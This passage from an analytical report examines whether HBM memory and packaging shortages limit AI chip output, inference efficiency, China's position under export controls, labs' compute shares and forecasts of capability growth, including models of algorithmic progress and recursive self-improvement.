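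Chen and colleagues then trained two models with equal compute, a looped one with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion. These are some of the scores, with the looped model making four passes:

| | Looped, 1.3 billion | Not looped, 2.9 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic per token in use | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 31.5 | 29.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 27.1 | 39.8 |
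| Average of 14 tests | 46.7 | 50.2 |

The extra arithmetic from looping made up for the missing parameters in reasoning but not in factual knowledge, which makes sense because a model can't work out a fact it has never stored. Looping also saves less memory bandwidth than capacity, because the chip usually has to read the repeated layers again on every pass.

### Smaller caches

When a large system serves long conversations, shrinking users' caches saves more memory than shrinking the model's weights. Kimi K2.6's weights take up less than 4% of a GB200 rack's memory. Storing them at 1 bit per weight instead of 4 would leave only 3% more room for caches, while halving each user's cache would nearly double the number of users the rack could serve.

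Estimates of the hardware resources needed for reasoning increasingly include memory. *Kinetics* (2025) argues that earlier work on giving models more compute per answer largely overlooked memory access, and counts it alongside arithmetic. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) divides a reasoning model's memory into weights and cache. The cache grows with the length of the answer and the number of attempts, so a small model that needs much longer answers may not save any memory.

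DeepSeek's latent attention shrinks the cache by storing one short list of numbers per token in each layer, which all the attention heads share. An ordinary model stores separate keys and values for every head. In Kimi K2.6, which uses latent attention, the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token. With 64 ordinary heads of 128 numbers each, it would take about 1 megabyte.

Many models compromise by having groups of attention heads share keys and values, which saves memory. The example model in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) needs 41.9 GB to store them for a 128,000-token conversation, whereas Kimi K2.6 needs about 4.5 GB.

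Latent attention requires more arithmetic than ordinary attention heads because each head compares lists of 512 numbers instead of 128. With 8,500 tokens in the cache, writing one more token takes about 51 billion extra operations but avoids reading 8.2 GB, which is about 6 operations per byte saved. A GB200 rack can do 625 operations at 8-bit precision in the time it takes to read one byte, so the extra arithmetic takes about 1% of the time that the avoided reading would. However, developers have to choose the design before they train the model.

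### Using idle arithmetic

Speculative decoding also spends arithmetic to save memory reads. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, then checking k drafted tokens in one pass produces on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With four drafts and an 80% chance of acceptance, that is 3.4 tokens for one reading of the weights, with about 50% more arithmetic per token. Eight drafts produce 4.3 tokens but take about twice the arithmetic of ordinary decoding. The reply is as good as the large model's own, and the extra work is almost free as long as the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

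Larger batches exploit the same idle time. Once the arithmetic units are busy, neither method raises total output any further.

Better software can bring a system close to the limit of its hardware. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's software reached three times the peak output of vLLM, a popular serving program, on the same B200 chips. With 64 to 256 agents at once, it came within about 10% of doubleAI's estimate of the hardware's maximum. These results come from doubleAI's own test of a product it is promoting, and the test covered only one model. If the estimate is right, better software can add little more for that model on those chips.

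### Moving data out of HBM

Some data doesn't need HBM's speed, such as idle caches, which can sit in ordinary memory until the user returns. They are then copied back over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the chips around it. PCIe is 125 times slower than a B200's HBM, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*. Copying the 41.9 GB cache over it takes about two thirds of a second, which is acceptable once per reply. If the chip had to read the cache over PCIe for every token, it would write fewer than two tokens per second.

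Some models can also keep part of their knowledge in slower memory. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) adds a large table, called Engram, where a model looks up stored numbers for short sequences of tokens. With total parameters and training compute fixed, splitting the spare parameters between experts and the table gave a lower loss than using experts alone. Each doubling of the table's size reduced the loss by about the same amount.

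*Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) found that a model needs only 5 KB from the table per token in each layer that uses it. With two such layers, a rack that writes 400,000 tokens per second and reads eight times as many would fetch 36 GB per second, which a single PCIe connection could carry. The rack can also request the data while it is still working on the preceding layers. Larger models might need to fetch more per token.

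Operators can also buy different chips for prefill and decode. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies, according to Epoch AI. The PR is for prefill and has 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, probably from a type of memory related to that used in phones. The DT is for decode and has HBM with 4 TB/s. Prefill does enough arithmetic per byte to tolerate the slower memory. But the operator has to move caches between the chips, and one kind of chip sits idle if the balance of work changes.

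Ordinary memory is also scarce, but it takes only about a third as much wafer area per bit as HBM, so moving data out of HBM still saves silicon.

### Which savings can continue

| Saving | Main cost | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more text | Training compute and new text | Some, at a rising price |
| Lower precision | Accuracy, or more parameters | Little below 4 bits |
| Compressed cache | Arithmetic and a new model | Depends on new designs |
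| Speculative decoding | Arithmetic on rejected drafts | Until arithmetic is the limit |
| Larger batches | Slower replies and more caches | Until arithmetic or capacity is the limit |
| Separate prefill chips | Flexibility and data transfers | Mostly a single gain |
| Slower memory | Bandwidth | Depends on links and on ordinary memory supply |

Most of these savings have a limit. Algorithmic progress is the main one that has continued year after year. At the threefold annual rate, reaching the same loss takes about 42% fewer parameters each year. Developers may still need more memory in total, because they usually use such gains to build better models or support longer conversations.

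Falling prices are also evidence that savings have continued. In the October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart reports Roodman and Emberson's finding that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell about 13-fold a year over the past three years. Hardware has not improved nearly that fast, so most of the fall must have other causes, including better models and software. But prices also depend on competition, and Zhu estimates a much slower fall, by half each year.

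The easiest way to save memory is still to accept a weaker model. Li and Bye estimate that this increases the number of agents at least 11-fold.

### China under HBM controls

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of HBM to China. If substitution were hard, Chinese models should have fallen well behind.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. HBM is the main limit on Huawei's production. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 measured by computing power, or 3.2% measured by memory bandwidth.

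Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which use no HBM, so the company is already replacing HBM on a large scale. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because of cost and supply. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a major Chinese data centre with the power of 81,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that is 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre.

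The gap in capability is much smaller. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI has measured how far they trail the best closed models:

| Comparison | Published | Average lag |
|---|---|---:|
| Open and closed models, overall (ECI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Open and closed models, overall (ECI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
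| Open and closed models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The May figure is the latest overall estimate, as later estimates each cover a single skill. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The United States has received 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and China about 10%, a sevenfold difference. If capability depended only on effective compute, and effective compute grew tenfold a year in both countries, China would be about ten months behind. If it grew only as fast as the world's total AI compute, 3.3-fold a year, the lag would be about 20 months. Chinese developers are actually less than ten months behind. These estimates are rough because national totals don't show how much compute any one developer has.

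Chinese developers haven't yet had to rely on Chinese memory, so China's small lag is weaker evidence for easy substitution than it seems. Before the controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM.

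Smuggling adds to the supply. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Stewart calls this gap consistent with smuggling, though not proof of it. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, which the 10% share excludes because it is based on where chips are located.

Chinese hardware may therefore have contributed little to many of the best Chinese models. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

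Followers also have an advantage unrelated to memory, because they can read published research and train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. Both reduce the compute needed to catch up. They would help much less if every developer were short of memory, because the leaders have nobody to copy. China's record is therefore better evidence of how much compute a developer needs to follow the frontier than of how fast the frontier would move with less HBM.

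The shortage may also affect how much Chinese companies can sell more than it affects how good their best models are. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and open weights probably explain part of that difference.

A better test should come in 2027, once the stockpile has run out, though new imports could spoil it. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

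## Does a memory or packaging limit slow capability growth?

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with much less compute than their American rivals, but they had leaders to copy. A shortage that also affects the leaders could slow the frontier itself. The argument that it will do so has four steps:

1. Shortages of memory and packaging limit how many AI chips manufacturers can make.
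2. With fewer new chips, compute grows more slowly at the leading AI developers, or labs.
3. Researchers need compute for experiments, so better algorithms arrive more slowly too.
4. Capability growth is therefore proportional to compute growth. If one halves, so does the other.

### Will memory still limit chip output in 2028?

The memory maker SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, and long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). Its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026).

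Buyers also plan to use far more HBM than forecasters expected. 박 (2026), in *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?*, reports a Meritz Securities analyst's estimates of how much four companies want for 2028. Broadcom wants 35 to 40 billion gigabits, Nvidia 30 billion, Google 20 billion and AMD 10 billion. The total is 1.7 to 1.8 times the 55 billion gigabits market researchers forecast for the whole market. The analyst doesn't expect new investment to raise output until mid-2028 or later.

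These plans probably overstate demand. Buyers have a reason to ask for more than they need when supply is short. The list may also count some memory twice, because Broadcom supplies Google's AI chips. But even without Google's 20 billion gigabits, the total is about 1.4 times the forecast.

Memory makers could instead build too much. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that investors have begun to worry about this. A severe shortage in 2027 could still be followed by a glut by the end of 2028, because the new factories open around then.

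A limit on memory also limits compute only loosely, because chips can differ in how much arithmetic they do per gigabyte. The forecast supply of 55 billion gigabits of HBM would fill about 24 million B300s, which together have the arithmetic speed of 60 million H100s. Chip designers sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 210 million in 2028. To stay on that trend with the forecast HBM, the average new chip would have to do 3.5 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as a B300.

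Chipmakers can reduce the memory in each chip to some extent, and Nvidia already plans to put less in next year's flagship chip. The shortage may therefore reduce both the number of chips and the memory in each one. Chips with less memory would be fine for much of pretraining but worse for long conversations.

Sales data don't yet show a clear further slowdown. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth in new compute has fallen below 2.5-fold a year, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent drop may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, for which Nvidia had recorded no sales by July 2026.

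### How much room the leading labs have

Slower growth in the world's compute doesn't have to slow the leading labs, because they can take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much compute five labs used at the end of 2025. The last column divides the medians by the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were operating at the time, if chips take three months to install:

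| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used about 38% of the total, or about half if installation takes six months. The rest of the world's chips do things like recommending posts and advertisements, running open models, and generating images and video.

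OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. At those rates, Epoch AI calculates, OpenAI and Anthropic would double their combined share of about 20% in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. The room runs out sooner if the world's total grows more slowly or if all five labs try to expand at the same pace. Starting from the end of 2025, with the labs' compute growing fourfold a year, they would reach 80% of the world's compute at these times:

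| Labs | World total grows 3-fold a year | World total grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic (from 20%) | Late 2030 | End of 2028 |
| All five (from 38%) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 |

The 80% ceiling is arbitrary, and other users may refuse to give up that much. The labs also compete with one another for compute. Anthropic has rented the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceXAI. Deals like this don't increase the labs' total compute, but they can keep the leader's compute growing, which matters more for frontier capability.

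Recent spending suggests that the leading AI companies are still getting the chips they want. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, because rental prices rose in 2026 while the chips improved.

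Future models depend on the compute a lab uses for research and development (R&D), which can grow at a different rate from its total compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, but R&D had a larger share in 2024, so R&D compute grew more slowly than the total. A lab short of chips could move some from serving users back to R&D, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for more chips.

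Once the labs have taken most of the available chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold growth would then require investment in AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. So a chip shortage is unlikely to slow the leading one or two labs much before about 2028. After that it would affect them more, but money might limit them at the same time.

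### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Many important algorithms came from small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the original transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single B300 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed could repeat them in about 11 hours.

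A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, though some of those needed many chips to test. About half would still have been possible with only the compute that trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or with only eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP. That is still very little compute for a leading lab. Half of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, could perform that many operations in about 48 minutes.

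But Barnett counted only the experiments in successful papers, which leaves out failed ideas, much of the later testing at larger scale, and everything that labs keep secret. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training of released models. OpenAI probably would not have spent that much on research compute if a few chips were enough.

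Some algorithms also help large training runs more than small ones, as the transformer did. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods and extrapolated the differences to the compute budgets of 2023. At that scale, the improvements made since 2012 that they studied give a combined 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two account for 88% of the gain. At 10^16 FLOP, total algorithmic progress might have been just 20-fold.

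If compute stopped growing, this part of algorithmic progress would stop too. Researchers might also overlook an advance as important as the transformer, because its advantage could be too small to notice in an experiment that used little compute. Gundlach and colleagues list semiconductor supply among the limits that could slow algorithmic progress in this way.

The study's largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the result depends on a very long extrapolation. It also covers only the years through 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

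Researchers might be able to make up for scarce compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on four labs from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the equation

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

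If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, labs use σ% more of it per researcher. Researchers can replace compute fairly easily when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, a shortage of compute holds back even a very large research team.

The answer depends on whether the input is raw compute or experiments near the size of a lab's best model. With raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, so labs could easily substitute labour for it. They then used the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. Each of these had become more expensive, even though compute had become cheaper, because frontier models had grown so much. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is effectively zero and means that labour can't replace experiments at all.

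The data can't show which version is right, because there were only 27 observations and the research compute figures were a fixed third of estimated training compute. Researchers test many ideas on small models, which favours the first version, but Gundlach and colleagues' results are a reason to think that small tests miss some of the most important ideas.

Progress could also depend on compute with diminishing returns. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model of AI development to study international agreements to pause it. In the model,

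pace of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

Gan assumes that, at a given level of capability, the pace of progress grows with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. After two years of compute growing 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, a lab would have 39% as much compute and progress 63% as fast. Gan did not estimate the square root from data, so this calculation illustrates a possibility and is not evidence against a stronger effect.

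### A model in which capability follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues provide the most explicit version of the argument that capability growth is proportional to compute growth. Their model starts with two equations. (The letters have different meanings from those in the Chinchilla formula.)

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Human researchers don't appear because the model assumes experiments are the bottleneck.

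The rest follows in four steps, where g stands for a growth rate on a logarithmic scale:

1. Differentiating the first equation gives g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A), where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If algorithms improve faster than λ/β times the growth in E, then A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down. If they improve more slowly, it speeds up. It therefore settles at g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.
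3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, then C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, g_R. The time horizon then grows at g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R.
4. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates, so γ must have been constant. That makes F a power law, with Y proportional to (A × C)^γ.

If γ stays constant in future, then

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

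Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them should mostly reflect training compute. On logarithmic axes, a constant γ would give straight lines with the same slope for both families and every benchmark.

A single slope fit all the groups well, with a within-group R² of 0.906 across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest. After Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to correct for this, R² rose to 0.949. The slope, γ, was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

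This supports only part of the model. It rests on 30 data points from two families, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. More importantly, comparing models that use the same algorithms can't show whether a shortage of compute slows the discovery of better algorithms.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. With these projections, the horizon at a 50% success rate reaches one month of work in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At an 80% success rate, the horizon reaches one month seven years later than on the trend. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter today, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

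The delays could be even longer, because a curve that flattens slightly at high compute fitted the two families better, with an R² of 0.972. With that curve, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The forecast's dates already look too late. AI models reached a horizon of about a working week in November 2026. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach a working month of 167 hours in mid-2027. The forecast's estimate of how much a slowdown matters may still be right, since the slowdown in OpenAI's projections hasn't started.

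To apply the rule to a smaller slowdown, suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the new rate is ln 2.5 / ln 4, or 66%, of the old one. A doubling time of seven months becomes 7 / 0.66, or about 10.6 months, and the recent doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 5.4 months. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour working year would take 20 months longer in the first case and 10 months longer in the second.

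Much of this effect depends on the claim that improving algorithms requires compute. Data from Whitfill and colleagues imply that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold. If algorithms kept improving at 3.5-fold regardless of compute, the doubling time would rise from seven months to only 8.5. If they improved tenfold a year, as a newer Epoch AI estimate suggests, it would be about eight months. The more progress comes from algorithms, as Anthropic reports for its own models, the more the forecast depends on whether a compute shortage slows algorithmic improvement.

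### The record since 2024

Capability has recently grown faster while growth in new compute has slowed. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8.2 points a year before early 2024 and has risen by about 15.5 points a year since, according to Tech Jack Solutions' summary of Epoch AI's analysis. Over roughly the same period, growth in the compute of newly sold chips fell from about sixfold a year to 2.5-fold. The rate of capability growth almost doubled, whereas it would have halved if it had been proportional to growth in new compute.

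Growth in chip sales is therefore a poor guide to capability over a year or two. The record is also evidence against forecasting with a fixed ratio of capability growth to compute growth, because the ratio can change quickly when developers find a new way to use compute. With reasoning models, for example, developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute, because reinforcement learning had previously used very little.

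None of this shows that capability can keep growing quickly without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues' model uses a lab's R&D compute, not worldwide chip sales, and the leading labs' compute kept growing fast throughout. The chips sold during the 2023 surge also took time to install and longer to produce better models, so they probably contributed to the progress of 2024 and 2025. Progress might have been even faster with more chips.

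A proper test of the proportional model would need several years in which R&D compute at the leading labs grew clearly more slowly. If capability growth stayed the same, the model would be wrong. No such period has occurred since reasoning models arrived, and one may not come until the labs can no longer increase their share of the world's chips.

### If AI does the research

In their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute. Experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress in the model, so adding a million AI researchers would not speed it up. They acknowledge that the model would stop being accurate if such a speed-up began.

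Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI is to that point. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. That requires

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of effective compute > 1

Effective compute is measured here in natural-log units, so one unit is a 2.7-fold increase. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. From data on past models, they estimate that each unit of effective compute adds 6.5 ECI points. One extra ECI point would then have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%.

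Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per ECI point. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded over a 16-point rise in ECI. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the effect of each point is increasing.

The true threshold may be higher than 15%. At 6.5 ECI points per unit of effective compute, fourfold annual growth in training compute alone should have raised ECI by 9 points a year. It actually rose 8.2 points a year before 2024, which would leave no contribution from better algorithms. The 6.5-point estimate may be too high because newer models had both more compute and better algorithms. If each unit adds fewer points, each point has to help research more.

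Below the threshold, help from AI speeds up progress, but progress still depends on compute. With Cunningham and colleagues' figures, this feedback multiplies growth from all other sources by about 2.3. If their estimates stayed constant, halving the growth of compute and every other outside input would still halve capability growth in the long run. Above the threshold, progress could accelerate even with a fixed number of chips, at least until experiments or some other input ran short.

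AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Much of that compute runs long agent sessions, which need a lot of memory capacity and bandwidth. As AI does more of the research, a memory shortage could slow algorithmic progress directly, even if a lab has plenty of FLOP/s for experiments.

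### Three scenarios

If memory supply keeps pace with demand, either because the new factories open on time or because demand weakens, the leading labs' compute could continue to grow about fourfold a year for as long as they can afford it. Users might still find tokens scarce, because demand for them has recently grown much faster than Epoch AI expects supply to grow.

Alternatively, HBM could limit chip output through 2028. If the leading labs couldn't take chips from other users, their compute might grow only 2.5-fold a year in 2027 and 2028. By the end of 2028 they would have 61% less than with fourfold growth. In the proportional model, two years at 66% of the normal rate would delay progress by about eight months. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year regardless, the delay would be about four months. Either delay would stop growing once supply recovered. Whitfill and colleagues forecast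 delays of several years because the slowdown in their forecast is permanent.

Chipmakers could also respond to scarce HBM by putting less of it on each chip, so that FLOP/s would grow faster than memory. Pretraining would slow only slightly, but a reinforcement learning run that spends 80% of its time generating attempts would take up to 27% longer if the chips had a quarter less memory bandwidth than planned.

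The effects on time horizons and research in the table assume no self-sustaining acceleration:

| Scenario | Training | Deployment | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply keeps pace | Compute at leading labs grows about fourfold a year while they can afford it | Capacity for a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year, and prices fall if demand slows | No slowdown caused by memory |
| HBM binds through 2028 | Up to 61% less compute at leading labs by the end of 2028, but little or no loss for a lab that takes a larger share | Higher prices, with smaller buyers losing chips first | Up to four to eight months of progress lost by the end of 2028 |
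| Memory binds inference only | Pretraining almost unaffected, but reinforcement learning up to 27% slower with a quarter less bandwidth | Long agent sessions become scarce or expensive, while short requests suffer less | Small effect at first, growing as AI agents do more of the research |
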